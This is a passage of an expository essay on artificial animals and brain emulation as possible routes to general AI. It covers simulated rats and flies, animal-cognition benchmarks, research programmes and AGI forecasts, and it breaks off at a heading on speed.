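where a, b, c and d are positive constants. The prey multiply when predators are scarce, and the predators multiply when prey are plentiful. The equations contain no animals that see, learn or decide. The cycles therefore suggest that the simulated ecosystem works sensibly, but they're weak evidence that its animals are intelligent.

Another experiment was about copepods, tiny crustaceans that rise to the surface of the sea at night to feed and sink by day into darker water, where predators can't see them as well. After a million training steps, the simulated copepods moved up and down in the same daily rhythm. Nobody hardwired these movements, as Strannegård and colleagues point out, but the designers supplied much of the reason to migrate by making the copepods' happiness depend on light as well as energy. The copepods didn't have to discover that light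 brings danger.

The third experiment shows more clearly why an animal might need both reflexes and learning. Goats lived among beneficial green grass, mildly harmful yellow grass and deadly red grass. Some goats carried a gene for a reflex that stopped them from eating one of the colours. The gene against red grass eventually dominated the population, because a goat that eats red grass doesn't survive to learn from its mistake. The gene against yellow grass gave no clear advantage, since goats could learn to avoid that grass. Goats with the gene against green grass repeatedly died out and reappeared through mutation.

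These experiments use very simple worlds, and Strannegård and colleagues call the route to general AI worthy of further exploration rather than established. In the goat experiment, evolution selected among four genes that people had written and did not produce a new sense or a new way of learning.

### A virtual rat that imitates real ones

An animat that learns only from its needs may survive in ways that no real animal would. Researchers can make its movement more realistic by rewarding it for copying recordings of real animals.

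In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat body to study how brains control movement. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control*, they trained networks to perform several tasks with this body, then analysed the networks with methods neuroscientists use on brains. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) trained the virtual rat to imitate real rats and compared its network with the real rats' brains.

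The team let rats move freely in a round arena one metre wide. Six cameras filmed them while electrodes recorded neurons in the motor cortex or in part of the striatum, a deeper region that also helps control movement. The recordings covered 607 hours and 2,092 neurons in six rats. Software found 23 points on each rat's body in every frame and fitted a jointed skeleton to them.

The virtual rat has the same kind of skeleton, and its network controls it through 38 simulated motors at the joints. Fifty times a second, the network receives the current state of the virtual body and the poses that the real rat took next, usually over the following tenth of a second. It then has to find the twisting force at each joint that will produce those poses. Engineers call this inverse dynamics because it works backwards from movement to the forces that cause it.

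The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning on more than 840 clips, each five seconds long. The reward had five parts.

| What the reward depends on | Formula |
|---|---|
| Horizontal position of the body | exp(−100 d²) |
| Speed of the joints | exp(−0.1 d²) |
| Positions of the paws and other extremities | exp(−400 d²) |
| Direction the body faces | exp(−2 d²) |
| Force used | −0.015 × the average squared force |

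In the first four rows, d is the difference between the virtual rat and the real one. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. If distances are in metres, having one paw 5 centimetres out of place would reduce the third reward to 0.37. The last row discourages the rat from using more force than it needs.

The trained network could also imitate movements it had not been trained on, so the team ran it on all 607 hours. They then had both the network's activity and the recorded activity of real neurons for the same movements.

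### How well the virtual rat predicts real neurons

For each real neuron, Aldarondo and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts how many spikes it will fire in 20 milliseconds:

expected spikes = exp(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …).

In some versions, the inputs x were features of the real rat's movement, such as its joint angles, the speed of its body parts or the forces on its joints. In others, they were the activity of the virtual rat's network as it imitated the same movement. The researchers fitted the weights w and the constant b, then tested the predictions on data they hadn't used for fitting.

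The comparison covered 732 neurons in the striatum and 769 in the motor cortex. For most of the neurons that could be classified in each region, the virtual rat's network predicted activity better than any single description of the movement did (p < 0.001). This was true even though the descriptions came from the real rat and the virtual rat's movements differed slightly from it. The result shows only relative accuracy, because a network can predict a neuron better than posture does and still miss many of its spikes.

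The team also tested whether two behaviours that produced different activity in the network, such as walking and grooming, produced different activity in the rats' brains too. Networks that were better at imitation tended to resemble the brain more. Skill at imitation accounted for 18% to 63% of the variation in resemblance, depending on the region and the measure.

Realistic physics seems to matter. When the researchers trained networks on bodies with the wrong total weight or head weight, the networks were often worse at imitation and at predicting the activity of neurons. Networks trained to predict the body's next state, instead of the forces needed to reach it, also did worse. The results fit the idea that the two brain regions help to compute these forces, a calculation called inverse dynamics.

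These results don't show that a rat's brain does this in the same way as the network. Aldarondo and colleagues tried networks with several different internal structures, and all gave broadly similar results, so a good match can't be used to work out which structure the brain has. They also point out that some combination of movement measurements should predict the neurons' activity equally well, since the network is itself a complicated function of movement. They add that activity of this kind could support other processes, such as learning new movements.

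The virtual rat also has no hunger or curiosity. It needs a recording of a real rat's movements to follow, so it models how an animal carries out a movement but not how it decides to make one.

### The virtual fly and other bodies

Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) built the fly with 67 body segments mentioned earlier, which viewers could mistake for an emulation. They trained its network much like the rat's, rewarding it for following a real fly's path. A second network can use simulated vision to steer the one that controls flight. The virtual rat provides better evidence about brains, because its makers recorded neurons in the animals it imitates, but the fly shows that the method can produce flight as well as walking.

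Training used to need a large computing cluster. The 2024 rat took two or three days to train, with 4,000 copies practising at once. *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the method on a single graphics processor, where training takes roughly 6 to 20 hours. The paper applies the method to five bodies and reports how many practice steps each needed to reach 95% of its final score.

| Body | Steps of practice |
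|---|---|
| Mouse's arm | about 10 million |
| Fruit fly | about 120 million |
| Stick insect | about 200 million |
| Rat | about 650 million |
| Worm | about 700 million |

The worm took longest, although real worms have the simplest nervous system of the five and the virtual one only had to crawl. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its 95 simulated muscles make it hard to control. How hard an animal is to imitate therefore depends more on its body and range of movement than on its number of neurons, whereas in brain emulation almost the opposite is true.

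The new virtual rat's body was typically about 10 millimetres from where it should have been, less than 5% of a rat's length. Small errors build up, and if the rat strays too far, the program puts it back in the right position. About 75% of runs lasted 30 seconds without such a reset, and 40% lasted two minutes, even though the training clips were only five seconds long.

The method needs few recordings but a lot of practice. About 50 clips, or four minutes of film, gave most of the benefit. But 650 million steps, at the 2024 simulated rat's rate of 50 steps a second, would amount to 150 days of continuous practice, which is not how a real rat learns to walk.

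Imitation can also be a starting point for an animal that makes its own choices. One part of the network compresses the desired movement into a short code, and another turns the code into commands for the body. Zhang and colleagues kept the second part and replaced the first with a new network, which they trained to get the rat out of a bowl with uneven ground. The new network only had to learn where to go, because the old part already produced rat-like movement. Combining this system with Ecotwin's needs and reflexes would produce a more complete artificial animal than either project has built.

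### The embodied Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, a judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) proposes a version for animals. A robot or simulated animal passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the living animal's. Each species has its own test, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The 27 researchers who proposed it include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. They believe that matching animals' perception and movement would be most of the work of building general AI.

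One proposal is to start with worms and move through flies and fish to rodents and primates. The earliest tests would cover basic abilities, such as approaching food and avoiding threats. Later tests would require the artificial animal to combine sight with smell, find its way back to a place or weigh a reward against a danger. Researchers could score the results against large collections of recorded animal behaviour.

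The test's difficulty depends on what the judge is allowed to do. Suppose a judge watches 100 short clips, each equally likely to show a real rat or a virtual one. A judge who was guessing would get 60 or more right about 3% of the time, so a score of 60 would suggest that the judge can see a difference. But a virtual rat that copies recordings might pass this test without being able to do anything on its own, and a film of a real rat would pass it. A useful test would let the judge move the food, block a path or introduce another animal, and compare how the real and artificial animals respond.

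In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing. One of them, Bence Ölveczky, runs the Harvard laboratory that recorded the rats. Researchers have since produced much of what such a test would need, including realistic bodies, fast physics engines and long recordings of behaviour. A full test would also require an agreed list of behaviours, a scoring method and a pass mark, and no one has yet run one on the virtual animals described here.

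### Turning animal experiments into tests for AI

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) adapts experiments from research on animal cognition to test what artificial animals can work out, without requiring them to look or move like real ones. The artificial animal is a plain ball in a fenced arena. It can roll forwards or backwards and turn, and it receives a camera image and its own speed. Green balls are food, red balls carry a penalty, and the experimenter can add walls, ramps, tubes and boxes. The artificial animal loses a little reward at every step, so it does better by finishing quickly.

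In the detour task, a classic animal experiment, food lies inside a transparent tube. The animal can see the food but can't reach it through the side, so it has to turn away from the food and walk around to an open end. An experimenter can build the same task in the arena. A program that has only learned to turn until the green ball is in the middle of its view and then go forwards will push against the side of the tube until time runs out.

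If the food rolled behind a solid wall, this would become a test of object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. The camera image would then contain no green, and the program would have to remember where the food went. In some tests the lights even go out, so the animal has to find its way from memory.

Such tests are informative only if the program hasn't practised them. Beyret and colleagues demonstrated this with two programs that used the same learning algorithm. One trained on mazes divided into a 2 × 2 grid, while the other trained without mazes, in arenas with a growing number of randomly placed walls. The table shows how often each found the food in four kinds of maze.

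| Test | Trained on 2 × 2 mazes | Trained on random walls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 maze | 99% | 64% |
| 3 × 3 maze | 78% | 70% |
| Scrambled maze | 55% | 53% |
| Circular maze | 41% | 39% |

The first program scored 99%, but its score fell by 58 points when the maze was circular. With more varied training, the second program's score fell by only 25 points. It still scored lower than the first on every maze, though by only two points on the scrambled and circular ones. The first program's drop shows how misleading a score can be when the test resembles the training.

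The organisers of the Animal-AI Olympics, a 2019 competition, wrote 300 tests of ten abilities, ranging from finding food and avoiding harm to counting, object permanence and causal reasoning. They kept the tests secret, but entrants could train their programs however they liked in the competition's arena. Most of the tests were versions of ones that animals had passed. Roundworms can solve a few of the easiest, but only animals such as crows and chimpanzees can solve the hardest.

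Halfway through the competition, the best programs scored about 40%, while people scored close to 100%. All the leading entries used reinforcement learning. They did best at navigation and choosing between rewards, and much worse when they had to plan or keep track of hidden objects. These scores are seven years old, so they don't show how well today's AI would do.

Later researchers used the same arena to compare AI systems with children. In 2024, Mecattaf and colleagues let general-purpose language models control the ball without special training. The models completed some of the tasks, but children did better. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so this result may also be out of date.

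Comparisons with animals are harder to interpret. Shevlin and colleagues point out that an animal with the ability a test is supposed to measure may still fail because it can't resist going straight for the food. Animals also differ in their senses and in how they handle objects. An AI system doesn't share an evolutionary history with these animals, so passing the same test could mean something quite different. This is why the Animal-AI tests include simple checks, such as whether a program reliably goes for food in an empty arena.

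### What this approach gains and loses

Researchers have had the roundworm's connectome for 40 years and still can't simulate everything the worm does. Zhang and colleagues trained a virtual worm to crawl realistically using recordings of worm movement and no connectome. For building a machine that moves like an animal, imitation takes far less work than emulation, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to scan a mouse's brain.

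Animats also include learning from the start. An Ecotwin animal adjusts its behaviour at every time step, whereas the synapses in the connectome-based fly model never change. The builder can give an animat new senses or a new body and train it again. Anyone making the same changes to an emulated brain would have to work out how to connect the new parts to existing neurons.

The approach gives up any assurance that the artificial animal works like the original inside. The virtual worm's network has no neurons that correspond to a real worm's, so it can't be used to predict what will happen when an experimenter silences a particular neuron in the real worm. The comparison between the virtual rat and real neurons partly addresses this problem, but it matches patterns of activity rather than individual cells.

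Animat builders also have to guess at an animal's innate drives, the built-in rewards and aversions that steer what it learns and does. An accurate enough copy of a brain would include these drives even if nobody understood them. In Ecotwin, people write the drives by hand, and the animal lacks any they leave out. For example, a deer whose happiness depends only on its energy and the smell of wolves has no reason to look after a fawn.

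## Whether animal intelligence leads to general intelligence, and whether this route could arrive first

Artificial animals could lead to AGI only if animal intelligence makes up most of general intelligence and researchers can work out how to add the rest. For this route to produce the first AGI, researchers would also have to succeed before the companies that train AI on human text build AGI.

### Perception and movement came first

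Animals have been sensing and moving for more than 500 million years. Zador and colleagues argue that the circuits for this already contain the basic ingredients of intelligence, which they list as adaptability, flexibility and the ability to draw general conclusions from a few observations. They quote the robotics pioneer Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old" and said it works only because much older, unconscious skills support it. They think that once an AI system could faithfully imitate one species, adapting it to imitate others, even humans, might be straightforward.

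Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further. He says in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025) that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and he calls language "a small veneer on the surface". In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he points out that squirrels always find a way into a bird feeder, whatever obstacles its owner adds. There he puts the skilled use of language at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. This is a much larger share than "a small veneer" suggests, and neither description is based on a measurement.

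By Moravec's dates, abstract thought has existed for about 0.02% of the history of animals. If the time evolution spent on an ability shows how hard it is to build, reasoning should be easy to add to a good artificial animal. But evolution had no goal of producing reasoning, and the last step may have been quick but very unlikely, since evolution produced countless capable animals over 500 million years and only one living species builds rockets. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, says in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that he finds this step surprising, because he would have expected evolution to get stuck on animals with bigger muscles.

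Engineers can aim for reasoning directly, so a step that was unlikely for evolution might still be easy for them. The time evolution took is weak evidence of how hard that step would be to engineer.

AI has developed in the opposite order, with abstract skills coming before physical ones. Programs beat chess champions long before a robot could set up the pieces, and language models now do advanced mathematics although nobody has built a machine that can match a squirrel's abilities. This counts against the idea that an AI needs an animal's skills before it can think abstractly. Sutton replies that language models imitate people, who do have a model of the world. If he is right, language models have acquired the results of animal intelligence from human writing. But a law firm could still use an AI to draft contracts, wherever its ability came from.

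### An enlarged version of a common design

The human cortex has the same basic layers as a mouse's and much the same types of cell. Many neuroscientists therefore see it as largely an enlarged version of a design that all mammals share. Parts of the cortex can also take over each other's work to some extent. In one set of experiments, researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and the ferrets later used that part to detect lights. If the cortex is a single general-purpose learning system, researchers who had copied a mouse's cortex might reach human abilities by enlarging the copy.

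Patel reports a similar idea from the writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman. They think primates and birds each evolved a way of learning that works better in a bigger brain, but that only humans lived in circumstances that kept favouring bigger brains. A crow with a much bigger brain would be too heavy to fly. Humans had hands that made it worth learning to use tools, and cooked food that supplied energy for a larger brain. An artificial crow wouldn't have to fly, so its designers could enlarge its brain as far as their computers allowed.

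Patel also suggests that this way of learning evolved almost as soon as it could, because squirrel-like intelligence appeared right after the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal types more than 500 million years ago. That would imply a fairly simple algorithm. However, the first mammals appeared roughly 300 million years later, which left plenty of time for a complicated one to evolve.

Elephants have three times as many neurons as humans, but about 98% of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement. According to counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, an elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. Elephants are therefore weak evidence that adding neurons isn't enough for general intelligence.

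The number of neurons in the cortex doesn't put humans ahead of every animal, though. One estimate gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion, more than twice the human number. Karpathy suggests that sea animals have fewer uses for intelligence because, for example, they can't make fire. If so, a whale's brain might achieve much more in a better environment, which the designers of an artificial animal could provide. Another possible explanation is that human neurons are connected in a way that whale neurons aren't. Nobody knows which explanation is right, and someone enlarging a copied mouse brain would need to know.

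### Language and culture

Apart from humans, none of the species that researchers are trying to copy has language or builds up knowledge over many generations. In his interview with Sutton, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation of why this matters. No one could work out alone how to live by hunting seals in the Arctic, because a hunter has to know how to find a seal, make the bait and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. People learned these things by copying their elders and making small improvements, which the next generation copied.

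Sutton accepts this account but says such learning is a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which all animals share. His business partner, Khurram Javed, asks whether people 1,000 years ago were less intelligent than we are. They had the same brains and would presumably have learned modern skills if they had grown up with modern culture.

This is a good argument that culture explains most of the difference between a medieval farmer and a rocket engineer, but culture doesn't explain the difference between a person and a squirrel. A squirrel raised in a house full of books would not learn to read, and even chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned to hold a conversation. Something in the human brain lets us absorb culture, and a perfect copy of a squirrel's brain would lack it.

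The change that gave humans general intelligence may be small, because humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor only about six million years ago. But it can still be hard to find if nobody knows what to look for, and the animals whose brains researchers can map soonest are the least likely to provide clues.

An artificial animal that could absorb culture would have a large advantage over early humans, because it could start with the knowledge people have already written down. Patel mentions an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that people had modern brains by about 60,000 years ago but didn't start farming until 50,000 years later, because they first had to build up enough knowledge.

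Sutton also argues that imitation is not a basic learning process in animals. Young songbirds look like a counterexample, because they learn their songs from adults. He would probably reply that a bird hears only the sound it should make, and has to discover the right muscle movements by trial and error. Children may learn to pronounce words in the same way. But a child who can already speak can learn a fact by hearing it once, and science depends on this kind of learning.

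### A working copy that nobody understands

Sutton's claim is about understanding a squirrel. Emulation could produce a working squirrel that nobody understands.

Researchers who wanted something more intelligent than a squirrel would then have to try enhancement, which means changing a running emulation to make it more capable. Suppose they tried to enlarge a copied mouse cortex a thousandfold. The connectome would show how an adult mouse's neurons are connected, but not how a growing brain connects new ones. Duplicating the existing neurons wouldn't solve this, because their synapses hold what one mouse has learned and the copies would only repeat it. The new neurons would need to learn something different, and most of today's connectome-based models can't learn.

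On the other hand, a running copy is much easier to study than a living brain. Researchers could stop it, rewind it, switch off any neuron and run thousands of slightly different versions side by side. That should help them learn which parts matter, but complete access doesn't guarantee understanding. Engineers can read every number inside a language model, for example, and still can't reliably explain why it makes a particular decision.

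Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI based on the brain's principles, argues that brain-inspired AI would arrive before brain emulation, because researchers would reverse-engineer the brain's learning algorithm before they could emulate a brain. An emulation that can learn needs correct rules for how synapses change. Anyone who understood those rules could use them to train a new artificial network from scratch, without scanning a brain.

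The size of the genome supports the idea that the learning algorithm is a smaller target than the connectome. Patel points out that human DNA can't specify every synapse. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so even if the genome did nothing else, it would have only one bit for roughly every 17,000 synapses. It must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain and for learning. Recording which of 86 billion neurons each synapse connects to takes about 36 bits per synapse, so a full connectome would hold some 600,000 times as much information as the genome.

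But compact rules may be hard to discover. Researchers might measure how synapses change, one kind at a time, and end up with thousands of numbers that make an emulation work but that nobody can simplify. Sandberg and Bostrom had this in mind when they suggested that an emulation needs only a database of parts and local rules. In that case, a working copy could come first. Byrnes's argument is still more plausible, because emulators would have to test and correct their rules many times, and would learn something from each correction about how the brain learns.

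### Why Clune expects copying to be slower

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes three ways to build general AI. On the "manual path", researchers invent the components of intelligence one by one and fit them together. With "AI-generating algorithms", they write a program that searches for good network designs, learning methods and training environments, much as evolution did. On the "mimic path", neuroscientists recreate an animal's brain, especially a human's, in as much detail as they can.

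Clune thinks the mimic path is unlikely to be the fastest, mainly because it rules out simplifications that would save computation. If an ordinary artificial neural network could do everything that a small column of cortex does, an engineer would use the network, but someone committed to mimicking the brain would still simulate the column in all its computationally demanding detail. He adds that it is very hard to build instruments for observing activity inside a working brain, and that the people trying to mimic brains often have aims other than AGI.

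Researchers who emulate brains do simplify them. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues, for example, treats every neuron as a point and uses the same equation for all of them. An engineer only has to check whether the system does its job, but researchers emulating a brain have to compare the simpler model with the animal to show that a simplification is harmless, so they need the difficult measurements anyway.

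Animats such as those in Ecotwin are closest to Clune's AI-generating algorithms, which he thought slightly more likely to succeed first than the manual path. He argues that simulated animals stop improving when their world stops presenting new problems. No amount of practice in virtual football will teach a program to write poetry. His team's program POET therefore changes the world as well as the animals:

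1. It trains a simple walking robot on an easy obstacle course.
2. When the robot does well enough, POET copies the course and changes it slightly, for example by widening a gap.
3. It tests all its current robots on the new course, and discards the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any.
4. It copies the best robot to the new course and trains it there, while the original robot continues on the old one.

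When a robot was stuck on one course, POET often made progress by replacing it with a robot from another. But the courses differed only in features such as hills, gaps and tree stumps, so the robots learned only to cross rough ground. Ecotwin would also need a way to create richer worlds automatically, which Clune saw as the least understood part of his plan.

So far Clune's low ranking of the mimic path looks right. But the leading systems of 2026 mostly use network designs invented by people and trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and they did not come from worlds like POET's. Clune had allowed for this, noting that the manual path might need only a few components.

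### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy says that today's AI companies are building "ghosts" rather than animals. His ghosts are purely digital systems that learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. His example of an animal is a zebra, which can run after its mother a few minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how by trial and error. Evolution built the ability in, and Karpathy doesn't know how anyone could repeat that process on a computer. He calls training on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a system a lot of built-in knowledge and ability before it starts to learn from rewards. Emulation would be another substitute, since a copy of a zebra's brain would include whatever evolution had put there.

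Sutton and Karpathy disagree about animals as well as AI. Sutton thinks squirrels are clever because they learn so well from experience. Karpathy thinks that much of the apparent learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that animals use trial-and-error learning mostly for simple movements. If Sutton is right, researchers need the learning algorithm, which they can get without copying a particular squirrel's synapses. If Karpathy is right, more of the animal's ability lies in wiring that its genes produce, so a connectome would be more useful. But that wiring would mainly help with things squirrels already do, such as climbing, and much less with reading or physics.

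They do agree that language models can't go on learning from experience as squirrels and most other animals do. A model's weights stop changing when its training ends. It can still use the text in its context, meaning the text it is currently processing, but this is a different kind of memory. For Meta's Llama 3, Patel calculates that training stored only about 0.07 bits in the weights for each token of text (a word or part of one). By contrast, the model's working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes for every token it reads. This makes its memory of the current conversation very detailed, but a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes.

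In October 2025 Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to fix problems like this, and compared the best AI agents to schoolchildren with perfect memories. By June 2026 he sounded more impressed. In a post about Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, he wrote that working software increasingly "comes out on a tap".

### The Astera Institute

Some well-funded researchers want to use the brain's principles without copying a brain. The Astera Institute, a private research organisation, has supported such work since 2020. Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million over ten years. Two months later its chief executive, McCaleb (2026), said in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that the institute was committing over $1 billion to its AGI work over the coming decade.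 It's unclear whether this sum includes the $600 million for neuroscience.

Tsao is known for showing how neurons represent faces and other objects. She now wants to test whether the brain builds its picture of the world from basic units and rules for combining them, much as a language combines words using grammar. Her team will first record the activity of many neurons while animals see and do many different things, then use the proposed rules to write new patterns of activity into the brain. If the rules are correct, researchers might combine the pattern for "blue" with the pattern for "square" and make an animal behave as though it sees a blue square. This would be a much stronger test than recording alone, because the researchers would have to predict the effect in advance.

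George came from Google DeepMind. He had earlier gained attention at the company Vicarious for a program that learned from relatively few examples to solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. His division at Astera aims to build systems that adapt continuously, work out which of their past actions led to a reward, and organise their memories in layers. It also plans to build "world models", which predict what will happen next, and use them to plan far ahead.

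Astera says its ideas remain hypotheses, and neither programme appears to have published a major result yet. Astera plans to publish Tsao's research outside traditional journals. This should make results available sooner, but outsiders will have to judge them without the usual peer review.

The Astera Institute says in *Neuro-AI* that it measures progress with tasks on which people do much better than the best AI. Such tasks are a sensible way to identify what current AI lacks, but they are getting harder to find, and AI may close the gap on a task before a project ends.

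### Sutton's Oak Lab

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026, after leaving John Carmack's AI company Keen Technologies. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework it thoroughly. The company plans to build AI agents that learn from their own experience throughout their lives. He and Javed take inspiration from animals but aren't trying to copy them.

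The main technical obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting". When an artificial neural network learns something new from a single example, it often overwrites what it knew before. In ordinary training, each weight w changes according to a rule like

w_i ← w_i − α_i g_i.

Here g_i is the gradient, which measures how a change in that weight would affect the error, and α_i is the step size, which sets how far the weight moves. Suppose a new example gives two weights the same gradient of 2. If both have a step size of 0.1, both change by 0.2, even if the first weight stores something important about another task. If the system has learned to use a step size of 0.001 for the first weight, it changes by only 0.002 and the system keeps the old knowledge. Many training methods already adjust step sizes by a fixed formula, but Sutton wants the system to learn the right step size for each weight.

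The lab's other method is to keep adding new units with random weights. A conventional network gets random weights only at the start and gradually loses this variety as it learns. Sutton and his colleagues published an algorithm, continual backpropagation, that keeps adding a little randomness. Normal training then determines which of the new units are useful.

These methods are part of a larger design called Oak, which Sutton presented in 2025. As Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) explains, all its parts learn continually, and it creates its own abstractions in five steps. A squirrel offers a convenient illustration:

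1. It learns to recognise something useful, such as being on top of the bird feeder.
2. It makes reaching the top of the feeder a goal.
3. It learns a skill that achieves the goal.
4. It learns to predict what will happen if it uses the skill.
5. It uses the prediction in a longer plan, such as collecting food before winter.

Because the squirrel can now treat "get onto the feeder" as a single action, it can plan without thinking about each jump. It can also use the skill to learn more complicated ones. Sutton hopes the same process could eventually produce abstractions as large as taking a plane to another city.

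Oak Lab's long-term goal is a system with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible today, because storing the parameters alone would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it may be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton's supporting calculation assumes that computers become twice as efficient every 18 months. That gives a hundredfold improvement in ten years, enough to reduce a system's power use from 2,000 watts to 20. In five years the improvement would be only about tenfold, so reaching 20 watts by then would require a system that already runs on 200 watts.

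The lab has not yet shown a system that combines these methods at large scale, and continual backpropagation predates the company. Javed expects performance to drop before it improves, because the new methods require training from scratch and won't match the best language models at first. Early failures will therefore be hard to interpret.

Other companies are trying to fix the same weakness. Fortune (2026) lists Adaption Labs, Jerry Tworek's Core Automation and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence among the start-ups that want AI to learn continuously. If any of them succeeds, AI will gain one of the main advantages of animals without anyone copying an animal.

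### Which could come first

Text-trained AI has improved very quickly since Zador and colleagues made their case in 2022. Companies now also use rewards to train these systems on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. When the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

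Sutton wouldn't regard this as an answer to his criticism. He says mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an animal has to learn how the world works by acting in it. ARC-AGI-3 is a fairer test of his view, because the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. People can complete all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best AI score of 0.5% around the test's release in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. The model's weights stayed fixed during the games, so good notes and a long context can apparently substitute for some of the learning an animal would need.

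Open-ended research remains harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This fits Javed's view that current systems are poor at forming new abstractions, although two cases are too few to settle the question.

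Forecasts of AGI vary widely, partly because forecasters define it differently. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that a "weakly general" AI would arrive in August 2028 and the first general one in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a very demanding definition, under which AI must outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute thinks its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

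| Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Emulated brain with fewer than a million neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025) | possibly within the decade |
| Full emulation of a fruit fly or zebrafish brain (Allen Institute, 2026) | 2029–2034 |
| Mouse connectome, without a working model (Schons, 2026) | about five years of work |
| Human brain emulation (Allen Institute, 2026) | probably a few decades |
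| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, 2026) | August 2028 |
| First general AI (Metaculus, 2026) | October 2032 |
| AGI under the demanding definition (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 2050 |

An emulated fly could well arrive before AGI, but it wouldn't be generally intelligent. An emulated human would be, but by most of these dates it would arrive after AGI. A mouse is harder to judge, but even if someone started mapping a mouse brain now, the map would be finished in about 2031 on Schons's optimistic estimate. Researchers would then need a model that learns. They would also need a way to turn an emulated mouse into something that can use language, and no one has a date or a plan for that.

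Copying brains could still produce AGI first if text-trained AI stalls for decades, or if governments impose a long ban on training more capable systems. Brain-inspired AI has a better chance because it doesn't have to wait for a brain scan. However, the companies that train language models can adopt any useful principle that Astera or Oak Lab publishes, so the first AGI might use something learned from animals but still be trained mostly on human text.

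### Whether AI could speed up emulation

AI has already made emulation faster, mainly through proofreading programs such as PATHFINDER. More capable AI could also design experiments, write simulation software and fit models to recordings.

It would do less for the physical work. Imaging accounts for about five of the 17 years in Wellcome's estimate for a mouse connectome. If the stages follow one another and AI makes everything except the imaging s times faster, the total in years is

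5 + 12/s.

Speeding up everything except the imaging tenfold would reduce the project from 17 years to 6.2. No such speed-up could reduce it below five years, because Wellcome's 20 microscopes would need that long to do the imaging. To go faster, the project would have to buy more microscopes. With 100, it could finish the imaging in one year.

Some steps take time no matter how much money is available. Researchers who grow neurons in a dish to measure how synapses change have to wait one to three months for the cells to mature. The whole method would also need to be tested on mice before it was used on a human brain, because scanning destroys the brain and researchers couldn't go back for anything they had missed. A 2026 memo on emulation's role in AI safety estimates that, even with help from very advanced AI, emulating a human would take at least six months and quite possibly more than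 a year.

An AI that could do nearly all the thinking for such a project would be close to AGI, so the emulation couldn't be the first AGI. More limited AI could bring an emulated mouse forward by several years, as PATHFINDER is starting to do. But the same tools would help researchers look for the brain's learning rules, and anyone who found those rules could start training a new system without waiting for the brain imaging to finish.

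## Whether artificial animals would outperform humans through speed and communication

The argument that an artificial animal would outperform people, although the living animal does not, needs four premises:

1. The artificial animal keeps the living animal's abilities.
2. It runs faster than the living animal.
3. Its owner can copy it at will.
4. The copies exchange information as fast as computers do.

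No one appears to have defended this whole argument for animals. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* comes closest, but it is about human brains. It argues that if uploaded people ran on fast hardware and could be copied like ordinary files, one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, and humanity would be unlikely to keep up. Speed and numbers alone could put those uploads ahead because they would start with human abilities, while an emulated mouse would start with only those of a mouse.

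### Why clock speed is the wrong measure

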